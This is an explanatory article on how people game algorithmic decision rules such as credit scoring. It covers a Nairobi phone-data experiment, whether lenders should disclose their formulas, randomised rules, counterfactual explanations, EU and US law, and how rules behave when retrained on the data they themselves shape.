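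Lenders in Kenya use similar data to score borrowers, and about 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

In the first phase, the researchers measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks, participants got a fixed payment whatever they did. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A few offers deducted money for each action instead.

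They assumed quadratic costs, as in the model above, which fitted reasonably well, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards. They estimated that a reward of one cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls. People could increase the number of texts they received almost as easily as the number they sent, presumably by asking friends to write. The average length of a call hardly changed.

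People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, which matters for the choice of slope. Those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier than the rest, so most of the difference came from things the researchers hadn't observed.

In the final phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that the participant had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers compared standard and robust rules across eight characteristics. They fitted the standard rules with LASSO, a common method that builds a weighted sum and drops the least useful features. For the robust rules, they used the estimated costs to anticipate how people would respond. Each rule could use at most three behaviours.

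For income, the standard rule took off 0.40 cents for each text sent, and added 0.07 for each text received and 0.63 for each call made. The robust rule cut the penalty for texts sent to 0.11 cents and ignored texts received. It also took off 0.12 cents for each evening text, which was somewhat harder to manipulate, and added 0.54 for each call.

Some participants, chosen at random, knew only which characteristic the app was meant to detect. Others saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical difference (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what they should have received given their true characteristics.

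| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (LASSO) | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Compared with keeping the same rules secret, disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% and of the robust rules by about 11%. Björkegren and colleagues report a loss of 9.3% for the robust rules because they compare the disclosed robust rules with the secret standard ones. An institution would face that loss if it gave up secrecy and switched from standard to robust rules at the same time.

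When the formula was public, the robust rules' error was 11% lower than the standard rules' error, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. When the formula was secret, their error was 2% lower, which could easily be luck. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), on the American Economic Association's website, gives the same four error figures.

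According to the appendix, the researchers chose the eight characteristics partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, so the advantage of the robust rules may be smaller for a typical characteristic. Phone use also predicted people's characteristics poorly. In the first week, ten measures of it together explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that robust rules limit the damage from manipulation than that they make good decisions.

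The researchers' model overestimated the standard rules' error after disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was much closer, at $4.02 compared with an actual $4.13. The model was also fairly good at predicting which disclosed rules would do worse than others, but only when it allowed for unobserved differences in people's ability to manipulate. Without that allowance, it did no better than assuming that nobody would respond. This supports the argument that unequal ability causes much of the harm.

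Few institutions will want to run weekly experiments for half a year to estimate costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations, a rule for predicting income that used the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave, but a rule for predicting intelligence gained nothing from them.

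The appendix also adapts the method to applicants an institution sees only once and to institutions that already use a rule. Both versions still require random variation in the rewards.

### Referring doubtful cases and screening in stages

An institution can also have a reviewer decide some cases instead of using a formula for all of them. Suppose the lender approves everyone who shows a score of 80 or above, refuses everyone below 60, and sends the rest to a reviewer who can tell who will repay. Qualified applicants who started between 60 and 80 can now leave their scores alone, because the reviewer will approve them. Unqualified applicants gain nothing by reaching 60, since the reviewer will refuse them, and they can't reach 80. The lender makes no errors and nobody raises their score, but the lender has to review a fifth of all applications.

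Real reviewers make mistakes, and applicants will respond to those too. If the reviewer wrongly approves a quarter of unqualified applicants, reaching 60 is worth 0.5 to them instead of 2, and they will add up to five points. Those who started between 55 and 60 join the queue, and the lender wrongly approves 1.25% of all applicants, compared with 20% if it used a cutoff of 60 and no review. But the reviewer needs some evidence that is hard for applicants to change, such as a year of bank statements. A reviewer who sees only the score can't distinguish an applicant who raised it to 60 from one who started there.

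Review is a second stage that only some applicants reach. When everyone must pass two stages, the second makes passing the first less valuable, which can discourage qualified applicants as well. Suppose the lender sets a first cutoff of 80 and then runs a check that catches every bad borrower but also wrongly refuses one good borrower in ten. Passing the first stage is then worth 1.8 to a qualified applicant, who will add at most 18 points. Qualified applicants who started between 60 and 62 give up, so the lender loses 2% of all applicants. The check wrongly refuses another 3.8%. With a first cutoff of 60, no qualified applicant would need to add points, and the lender would lose only the 4% whom the check wrongly refuses.

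Separate stages also let people reuse the same resources. Suppose a lender requires a card balance of zero and savings of at least $1,000. If it records both figures on the same day, an applicant who has $1,000 in savings and owes $1,000 on a card needs another $1,000 to pass. If it checks the card on Monday and the savings a week later, the applicant can pay off the card with the savings, pass the first check, then borrow the money back on the card and pass the second. Passing both checks this way costs almost nothing. The lender can prevent this by checking both figures together or repeating the first check at the end.

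### Wrong costs, new tricks and higher stakes

Every method that anticipates a response depends on an estimate of people's costs, and those costs can change after the institution fits its rule. Suppose an AI assistant halves everyone's cost of manipulation in the linear example. Each person's 1/c doubles, so its variance rises from 1 to 4. The slope of 0.59 then removes only 0.35 of the variance in y, even if the institution corrects the intercept. The best slope is now 0.42, which would remove 0.54. The Nairobi experiment ended in January 2020, before people could ask a chatbot how to appear to have a high income.

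A new trick can also make the assumed form of the cost wrong. With quadratic costs, each extra action is harder than the last, so people eventually stop. One person in the survey about Kenyan phone users imagined a call that costs 4 cents a minute and earns 2 cents a second. They would ring a friend, put the phone down and leave the line open all day. Each extra minute costs the same and brings in $1.20, so only a cap on the reward or the end of the day would stop the caller. An institution that had tested only rewards of a few cents a minute might never see this behaviour, so it would have no reason to model it.

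Higher stakes make such tricks more likely. In Nairobi, participants could earn at most about $10 in a week, and usually earned less than half of that. Few people would spend months studying an algorithm for $10, but many may once the reward is large enough, because the effort required is the same either way. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day. An institution that extrapolates from an experiment with small rewards will miss this change in behavior. It would learn more by trying the rule on a small random group with the real loan or job at stake.

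## Deciding what to disclose

In the Nairobi experiment, decision rules became less accurate once people could see the formula. An institution might conclude that it should say as little as possible. But it has choices between silence and full publication, and people can use each kind of disclosure differently. In the loan example, the options look like this:

| What the lender discloses | Example | What an applicant can do |
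|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "We assess every application carefully" | Guess from friends' results, ask an adviser or send test applications |
| The list of features | "We consider income, card balance and years in your job" | Work on the right features without knowing how far to go |
| Reasons for one decision | "We refused you because of your card balance" | Change that feature and reapply |
| A range of possible rules | "The cutoff is between 65 and 80" | Aim for the top, gamble on less or give up |
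| The full rule | "We approve scores of 60 or above" | Stop at exactly 60 |
| A randomised rule with public odds | "A score of 60 gives you an even chance" | Decide whether a better chance is worth the extra points |

### The case for secrecy

If applicants don't know that the score matters, nobody raises it. The lender can then keep its original cutoff of 60 and make no errors, and qualified applicants don't have to gain extra points. This works better than any published cutoff. Colombia's experience also supports secrecy, since scores began to cluster at the eligibility cutoff only after officials had received the formula.

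*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) proves that saying nothing about a cutoff never causes more wrong approvals than publishing it, although publishing it causes the fewest wrong refusals of any policy. Both results assume that people are judged on a single score, that they share the same beliefs about where the cutoff might be, and that the cutoff is at or above the level where people are truly qualified.

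Both results arise because people, whether or not they are qualified, will do less to get an uncertain approval than a certain one. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan may therefore prefer to keep its criteria secret. A benefits office that mainly wants to avoid turning away eligible families should publish its criteria.

### The price of opacity

Applicants rarely know nothing about how they are judged. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the secret score of SCHUFA, the main credit agency. Most people do something similar on a smaller scale when they question friends who have received loans.

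*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that fits a strategy-robust rule f and keeps it secret. Applicants respond to their own estimate of the rule, f̂. The price of opacity is err(f, f̂) − err(f, f), the error rate when applicants respond to their estimate minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule.

Suppose the lender secretly uses a cutoff of 80. An applicant with a score of 65 knows that the lender refused one friend with a score of 70 and approved another with 86. The applicant guesses that the cutoff is halfway between, at 78, pays for 13 points to reach it, and doesn't get the loan. If the lender had published the cutoff, the applicant would have paid for 15 points and been approved.

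If everyone guesses 78, the lender refuses all the qualified applicants who started between 60 and 80. The price of opacity is 20% of applicants, even though only 2% started between 78 and the real cutoff of 80. Guessing too high does less harm. If everyone guesses 82, the lender misses only the qualified applicants who started between 60 and 62, because they think the cutoff is out of reach.

Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose result changes under secrecy, and prove that the change is always from a yes to a no. Some of these refusals correct the published rule's mistakes, but they cannot correct more mistakes than that rule makes. The price of opacity is therefore positive if the enlargement set's share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

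Secrecy can also reduce errors. If the lender secretly keeps its cutoff at 60 and everyone guesses 58, nobody unqualified gets through, whereas publishing the cutoff would cause errors on 20% of applicants. Secrecy can therefore help when a rule makes no allowance for gaming. But it can make a rule far less accurate if the lender has raised the cutoff to 80 to allow for gaming, because applicants who don't know the cutoff can't work out how far to raise their scores.

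Ghalme and colleagues tested this with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American platform where people lend to each other. They used six features, including available credit and the number of credit inquiries, and simulated users who each fitted their own rule to a sample of other people's results. Secrecy lowered the robust rule's accuracy by about nine percentage points when users saw few results, and by about four even when each user saw 4,096. When users had few results to learn from, the secret rule refused roughly half of the qualified users who would have passed a public one.

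The researchers also used Prosper's old social network to simulate what particular users would learn from their contacts. The lender would have approved one user's original application, but it had refused all but one of that user's contacts. The user wrongly concluded that the application needed changes, made them and lost the loan.

Like the noisy-response model, the simulation assumes that people trust their guesses completely. It also uses Prosper's own credit grades as the truth, rather than data on whether people repaid. It is good evidence that small misunderstandings can cause many wrong refusals, but weaker evidence about how many a real lender should expect. A lender can also reduce the problem by finding out what applicants believe. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender that knows how people's guesses depend on its rule can learn a good secret rule from data in much the usual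 way.

### Releasing part of the rule

In Cohen and colleagues' model, people start with beliefs about which rule the institution might be using. The institution then names a set of rules that must include the real one. People rule out any rule outside that set and choose the change that gives them the best chance of acceptance for the effort or money it takes. A technology company does something similar when it tells candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees but doesn't give them the questions.

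Suppose a regulator has approved a loan cutoff of 70, so the lender can't change it. Applicants think every cutoff from 60 to 100 is equally likely. Approval is worth 2 and each point costs 0.1, as before.

- If the lender says nothing, an extra point raises an applicant's believed chance of approval by 1/40, which is worth 0.05. Nobody moves, and the lender wrongly refuses the 10% of applicants who started between 60 and 70.
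- If it publishes the cutoff, everyone from 50 upward can reach it, and the lender wrongly approves 10%.
- If it says that the cutoff is between 65 and 80, an extra point within that range adds 1/15 to the believed chance, which is worth about 0.13. Anyone who tries will therefore go all the way to 80, and only people who started at 60 or above find that worthwhile. The lender makes no errors.

A lender free to choose its cutoff could get the same result by publishing a cutoff of 80. Partial release is more useful when the best public rule is unavailable. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 2, people at 1.9 or above are qualified, and anyone will move up to one unit. The ideal public cutoff would be 2.9, which is off the scale. The best available cutoff is 2, which gets only 55% of decisions right if it is public. But if the cutoff is 2 and people think there is a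 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, only those who started above 1.9 will move to 2, and every decision is right. People in this example already held those beliefs before the institution disclosed anything, so it could have done just as well by saying nothing.

An institution needs to know what people believe before it can use this method. Even then, choosing the best set to release is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, although there is an efficient algorithm if people think every cutoff on a list is equally likely. The benefit also may not last. Once an applicant with a score of 72 gets a loan and tells friends, those friends know the cutoff can't be 80.

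In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) allow for this kind of learning. They study decision rules with a fairness constraint, such as equal approval rates for two groups. If the constraint is public, members of the advantaged group can exploit it and make the gap between the groups wider than it would be with no constraint. If it is secret, the institution accepts fewer qualified people. Lv and colleagues propose publishing a list of possible constraints without saying which is in force. In their experiments, this led to smaller gaps between groups and more approvals of qualified people than either full disclosure or secrecy. They also prove that people's beliefs converge on the real constraint as they learn from repeated decisions, so the method only slows disclosure.

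### Unequal access to information

When people learn a secret rule from those around them, what they learn depends on whom they know. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models groups that infer a scoring rule from their own members' features and scores. A group can learn only about differences that exist among its members. For example, if nobody in a neighbourhood has ever had a mortgage, its residents can't find out how the lender treats mortgages.

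The institution in this model chooses the rule that produces the most total improvement, but one group can still end up worse than it began. Suppose savings help people repay and the number of bank accounts doesn't. In one group, people with more accounts also have more savings, so rewarding accounts encourages them to save. In the other, people with more accounts tend to have slightly lower savings. Members of that group see that friends with many accounts score well, and they copy the whole pattern, including the lower savings. Bechavod and colleagues show that this harm can't occur when the groups' information doesn't overlap, because the institution can then encourage each group separately.

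An institution could give everyone the same vague information instead. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, study people who see each weight in a scoring rule with some random error. Suppose there is one feature with a weight of 1, raising it by d takes effort of cd²/2, and the error has variance σ². People who take what they see at face value have an average net gain of (1 − σ²)/2c. With perfect information, someone with c = 1 gains 0.5 and someone with c = 2 gains 0.25. If σ² is 2, they lose 0.5 and 0.25 on average. People who can change the feature more easily lose more because they change it more in response to bad information.

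People who allow for the error give the information less weight. Under this assumption, the gap between groups stays limited, and it is often smallest when the institution is neither fully open nor fully secret. However, Avasarala and colleagues measure the gap between groups, which can also be small when everyone is doing badly.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

A lender can also publish everything except the result of a random draw. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple case in which this helps. Half of the applicants are unqualified and have a score of 1, and the other half are qualified and have a score of 2. Moving from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth, and every rule without a random draw gets only 50% of decisions right. If the lender instead accepts everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with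 a 1, moving up raises an applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, a gain no greater than the cost. Nobody moves, and the lender gets 75% of decisions right.

Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their features. They prove that, for a broad family of costs, some rule that gives nobody a reason to change their features always achieves the highest efficiency. In the loan example, the lender could raise the chance of approval by five percentage points for each point of score, from zero at 50 to certainty at 70. Raising a score would then never be worth more than it costs. The lender would wrongly approve 2.5% of applicants and wrongly refuse another 2.5%. With a fixed cutoff of 80 it would make no errors, but qualified applicants would spend an average of 0.1 per applicant, measured as a share of what approval is worth. Efficiency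 is therefore 0.95 with the random rule and 0.90 with the fixed cutoff.

Randomness can also improve accuracy when people can raise their scores so much that even the highest possible cutoff is too low. If loan applicants could add up to 60 points, a cutoff of 100 would still wrongly approve 20% of them. If the chance of approval instead rose evenly from zero at a score of 30 to 100% at a score of 90, the lender would make the wrong decision on 15% of them.

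Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, look for similar gains when rules use several features. The best random rule can't be less accurate than the best fixed one, because a random rule can pick that fixed one every time. They argue that the best random rule is more accurate if the best fixed rules still make errors and there are two that nobody can satisfy with the same best response. For example, a lender might toss a coin to decide whether to judge people on savings or on card debt. But their proof assumes that people's best response to a rule is also the response that causes the most errors. This may not be true if qualified applicants also have to change their features to pass, because some of them will prepare for the wrong rule.

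A lender will also be tempted to abandon the draw. If nobody has changed their score, it sees everyone's true score and would make fewer mistakes by approving exactly those at 60 or above. Braverman and Garg prove that an institution is always tempted in this way when its random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. Competition makes this worse, since someone who starts at 55 has a 25% chance of approval from one lender but a 68% chance of at least one approval from four.

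They suggest adding noise to the features instead, for example by restricting the information institutions receive. An institution can then use an ordinary cutoff, and it has no precise score to go back to. In one of their examples, noise makes decisions more accurate overall and equally accurate for two groups with different manipulation costs. Regulators may find it easier to limit a lender's data than to make sure the lender keeps using a lottery.

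#### Drawing a new rule for each person

An institution that learns as it goes can draw a rule at random for each applicant and show the applicant either the drawn rule or only the odds. Hutton and colleagues note that showing the drawn rule is better for the institution, because the errors it makes in excess of the best fixed rule can then shrink as a share of applicants. If it shows only the odds, those excess errors may grow in proportion to the number of applicants.

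One of their algorithms assumes that at least one rule on a finite list makes no mistakes. It usually picks at random from the rules not yet proved wrong, but occasionally approves an applicant whatever their features. An applicant who knows they will be approved regardless has no reason to change their features, so the institution sees the true ones and can eliminate every rule that would have misjudged them. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, the algorithm would approve about 260 people this way.

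This reduces mistakes when the number of applicants is fairly small. Hutton and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, randomness can't improve on the known lower limit for methods without it. If no rule on the list is perfect, however, their best method makes on the order of √(T log n) excess errors for T applicants and n rules. That matches the best possible rate without manipulation. An earlier general method guaranteed only about T^(3/4).

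The theory assumes the institution knows which changes people can make and eventually learns every applicant's true label. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it couldn't apply these methods directly.

#### Treating like cases differently

Two applicants with a score of 65 would both repay, but under the random loan rule each has a one in four chance of refusal. Podimata points out that such rules may be legally problematic, and Braverman and Garg mention laws that require identical outcomes for identical applicants. A refused applicant also learns nothing useful from the decision, since the reason for the refusal is bad luck.

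Fixed rules can treat similar people differently too. A cutoff of 80 may require one good borrower to raise their score by 15 points and another to do nothing. Many people would still find this easier to accept than a lottery, because everyone faces the same requirement and can find out how to meet it. A lottery is easier to defend when there are too few places for everyone who qualifies. A lender that could afford to approve both applicants would have a harder time justifying a lottery between them. It could instead choose at random whose documents to check, and keep the same approval rule for everyone.

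### Explanations that work as instructions

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed a decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "We would have approved you if your card balance had been $1,000 lower." The applicant will probably treat this as advice about what to do before reapplying, so the lender should choose an explanation partly based on what will happen if people follow it.

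Suppose two explanations are both true: the applicant would have qualified with a lower card balance on the day of application, or with a lower average balance over the past year. Borrowing from a friend for a week would cost 0.2 and leave the risk of default unchanged. Paying down the debt would cost 1.2 and make repayment much more likely. Approval is worth 2 to the applicant, who would therefore be willing to do either. An explanation system that looks for the smallest or least costly change would recommend borrowing from the friend.

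A better system would recommend the easiest change that helps applicants repay and is worth making to get approved. Finding that change requires the same causal knowledge as choosing features. If an easy change gets applicants approved without helping them repay, the lender should also remove the feature it exploits from the rule, since applicants may discover the change without being told.

Stelios Tsirtsis and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez studied this choice in 2020, in work that Podimata summarises. In their version of the game, the institution announces a set of explanations instead of its rule, and people decide whether to follow them. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but each extra explanation tends to help less as the set grows, so efficient methods can find a reasonably good one. The institution can also choose the rule and the explanations together, and can require the set to include useful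 advice for different parts of the population.

Explanations also reveal the rule. If a lender that uses a single score tells an applicant who scored 50 that they needed ten more points, the applicant knows the cutoff is 60. A rule that adds up six weighted features is harder to work out, but six rejected applicants who compare exact explanations will often have enough information to do it. Giving a range or advising a safe margin would reveal less, but it may make people do more than they need to.

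### What the law requires

Many lenders can't legally choose complete secrecy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that a score from the credit agency SCHUFA can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid these rules just because a bank formally makes the final decision.

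Case C-203/22, from February 2025, concerned an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's.

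Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. This right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone the main duties for these systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so it is debatable whether the right already applies. The delay matters less in lending, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for human review and an explanation of an automated credit assessment.

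In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse credit to send an adverse-action notice with the specific main reasons or instructions for getting them. Lenders can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. But the official commentary lets them write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. It also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Applicants may therefore learn which features counted against them, but not how much those features would need to change.

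Neither the EU nor the United States generally requires a lender to publish its full formula, so a lender can keep the exact weights secret and still meet its duties. But it should assume that the explanations it gives will gradually reveal them.

### How long a secret lasts

If a rule stays the same and people can see its results, keeping it secret delays gaming but doesn't prevent it. Someone who can submit test applications with any score will find a cutoff between 0 and 100, to the nearest point, in at most seven tries. Limiting each verified person to one application every few months makes this much slower, but an adviser with hundreds of clients can still find the cutoff and sell it to people who can afford it.

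A lender with a secret rule can prepare by asking what would happen if the rule leaked. If the cutoff is 60, for example, its errors could jump from zero to 20% of applicants. The lender would need to notice quickly, perhaps by watching for a cluster of scores at 60, and have another rule ready. A secret may last long enough if the institution will use the rule only once, or if the reward is too small for anyone to study the rule.

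Secrecy works better as a defence when the institution can create a new secret for each decision. If a lender chooses at random whose documents to check, knowing whom it checked last week doesn't help an applicant predict whom it will check next. Similarly, a school can publish the syllabus for an exam and keep only the questions secret. If it writes new questions each year, studying last year's paper is no substitute for learning the subject.

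## Retraining after people have responded

A lender whose rule has leaked can fit a new one to the applications it now receives. If applicants adapt to that rule too, the lender can retrain again, without knowing how much money or effort manipulation takes for any of them. But each new rule changes the data used to fit the next one, so the rules may never stabilize. Even if they do, the final rule may not be a good one.

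Performative prediction gives a way to analyse this. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a rule, such as its weights and cutoff. The distribution map D(θ) gives the mix of features and outcomes that the institution will see once rule θ is in force. If ℓ(z; θ) is the rule's error on a record z, its performative risk is the average error on the data that the rule itself produces:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)].

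The performative optimum is the rule with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a rule that has the lowest error on the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The two can differ because retraining compares all rules on data produced by the current rule, although each rule would produce different data if used. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that an institution can check whether a rule is stable using data from that rule alone. To check that it is the performative optimum, the institution would have to know how people would respond to every other rule.

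### When retraining settles down

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. The site shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Suppose the average watch time for one video is 10 + e × p minutes, where p is the predicted watch time. The 10 minutes reflect the video's own appeal, and e measures how strongly the prediction affects watch time.

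If e is 0.5 and the site starts with a prediction of 0, people watch for 10 minutes. The site retrains and predicts 10, so people watch for 15. The next predictions are 15 and 17.5, and later ones approach 20. A prediction of 20 is a stable point, since people then watch for 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes. If e is 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22 and 36.4, and they keep growing as long as the formula holds. The effect can also be negative, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts heavy traffic. If e is −1, the predictions alternate between 0 and 10 forever.

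Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence, which depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond to the rule: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one set of data into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the rule or the data change.
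- The strong convexity γ is the least rate at which the error curves upward as the rule changes. A high γ means that the data point clearly to one best rule.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point θ_PS from any starting rule θ₀. After t rounds,

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

To see why, suppose the institution changes its rule by a distance d. The data move by at most εd, which changes the slope of the error by at most βεd. Since the error curves upward at a rate of at least γ, its minimum shifts by at most βεd/γ. If βε/γ is below 1, each round changes the rule by less than the round before. In the video example, β and γ are equal because the site minimises squared error, and ε is the size of e, so retraining converges if e is between −1 and 1.

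Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the theorem to the 1954 result on forecasts that come true, but the theorem also shows how to reach a stable rule by retraining.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with the records of 18,357 borrowers. Applicants could change three of ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. These changes did not affect whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but never settled when they were very easy to change. A variant that adjusts the rule only slightly in each round also settled when changes were hard, although none of the settings met the condition that guarantees this. The theorem may therefore be too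 pessimistic in practice. But the simulated applicants wanted only a lower predicted risk and had no cutoff to cross, so the data never jumped as they do in the loan example.

### Controlling strong feedback

Hardt shows that an institution can make retraining converge under strong feedback by penalising large predictions. Suppose people watch for 10 + ep minutes when the prediction is p. With a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, each new prediction is (10 + ep)/(1 + δ), and retraining converges if the absolute value of e is less than 1 + δ. For example, if e is 1.2 and δ is 0.5, the prediction settles at 33.3 minutes. People then watch for 50 minutes, so the prediction is stable but much too low.

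This may not matter to the site if it only wants to rank videos. The prediction for a video with an appeal of 20 minutes would settle at 66.7, so the ranking would be right, because the predictions affect both videos equally. If e were only 0.5 for the more appealing video, its prediction would settle at 20, and the site would rank it below the other one.

The site can also skip most of the retraining by calculating the stable point directly. In the first example, the prediction rose by 10 and then by 5, so e is 0.5 and the stable point is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. Hardt proves that two rounds are enough if the effect stays constant. But if people respond slowly and only half of the second increase has appeared when the site retrains, it will measure 12.5 minutes instead of 15 and wrongly calculate a stable point of 13.3.

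Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than using only the latest round, and can converge faster. In the traffic example, an app that weights the last two rounds equally would predict 10, 5, 2.5 and 6.25, and eventually settle at 5.

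### A stable rule can be a bad rule

Suppose the lender in the loan example starts with a cutoff of 60 and raises it slightly whenever most of the applicants bunched at the cutoff go on to default. At 65, the bunch contains everyone who started between 45 and 65, and three quarters of them default. At 70, half the bunch started in the fifties and half in the sixties, so only half default. The lender stops there and wrongly approves 10% of applicants, although a cutoff of 80 would produce no errors.

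The lender's data give it no reason to raise the cutoff above 70. If it raised the cutoff to 71, nearly all the applicants bunched at 70 would move up to 71, and it would lose only those who started between 50 and 51, who would have defaulted. But its records come from a cutoff of 70, where all these applicants have the same score, so raising the cutoff seems to lose as many good loans as bad ones.

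Every cutoff from 70 to 80 is stable in this way. A lender that starts at 60 and raises its cutoff stops at 70, the worst of them. If a default costs four times as much as a good loan earns, the lender will continue to 76, where it wrongly approves 4%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable point is close to the best rule when people respond weakly. The distance between the two is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the error changes with the data. The result requires strong convexity, which a simple count of wrong decisions doesn't have, so it doesn't apply to the loan example.

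A lender also learns only whether the people it approved repay. With a cutoff of 90, it would see no defaults, and its records wouldn't show that it was refusing a tenth of all applicants who would have repaid. One remedy is a hold-out set, a random group whose treatment doesn't depend on the rule. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of 84 works, describes this method and its ethical problems. A hospital that withholds recommended care to get data unaffected by its rule may harm patients. A lender could instead approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some defaults.

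Existing customers may also be a poor guide to new ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an institution can generalise when its predictions affect both the people in its data and the wider population. In the worst case, the people in the data behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The institution would then think its rule was working well while it failed on new applicants.

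### Retraining speed and who leads

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that an institution can reverse the usual order of play by retraining much faster than people adapt. If a spam filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers gain little by studying today's filter. They do better to write emails that will get through after the filter has reacted to them, so the spammers now lead and the filter follows. Some ride-sharing drivers have used this kind of strategy by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logging back on.

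Both sides can be better off when the institution follows. Suppose an outcome rises by one unit with each unit of a feature, and people can add up to two false units. An institution that leads knows they will add both, so it cuts the feature's weight from 1 to 0.2, and people gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If people lead, they know that adding *a* units will make the institution cut the weight to 1/(1 + *a*²), so they gain *a*/(1 + *a*²). Their gain is largest, at 0.5, when they add only one unit. The institution's error from manipulation also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25.

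This example works only if the institution's formula has no intercept, because an intercept could cancel out a change that everyone makes. It also treats people as a group. A single applicant has almost no effect on the next rule, so holding back makes sense only if many others do the same. Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. They support it with simulations but do not test it on real people.

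A lender can rarely retrain fast enough to keep up with people's responses, because it may wait years to see who repays. Even an institution that learns outcomes quickly has to decide how often to change its rule. Under greedy deployment, it releases an updated rule after every new record, while under lazy deployment it keeps updating the rule privately and releases it only after collecting many records. Both can reach a stable point, and the better choice depends on how strongly people respond and how burdensome each release is.

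### Searching for the best rule directly

To find the best rule instead of a stable one, an institution has to learn how people's responses change with the rule. Suppose the lender tries cutoffs of 60 and 70 on two random groups, waits to see who repays, and finds wrong-approval rates of 20% and 10%. A straight line through these results reaches zero at 80, the cutoff that retraining missed.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a general version of this method. The institution tries a variety of rules, fits a model of the distribution map to the results, and chooses the rule with the lowest predicted performative risk. The method can fail if there are too few data or the model has the wrong form. For instance, the lender's straight line leaves out the qualified applicants whom a cutoff above 80 would refuse.

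With a model of the distribution map, the institution can also use gradient descent. If p_θ(z) is the probability of seeing record z under rule θ, the slope of the performative risk is

∇PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[∇ℓ(z; θ) + ℓ(z; θ)·∇log p_θ(z)].

Changing the rule affects its error on the current data, and it also changes the data, because people respond to the new rule. Ordinary retraining accounts for only the first effect, so it can settle on a rule that is stable but not the best.

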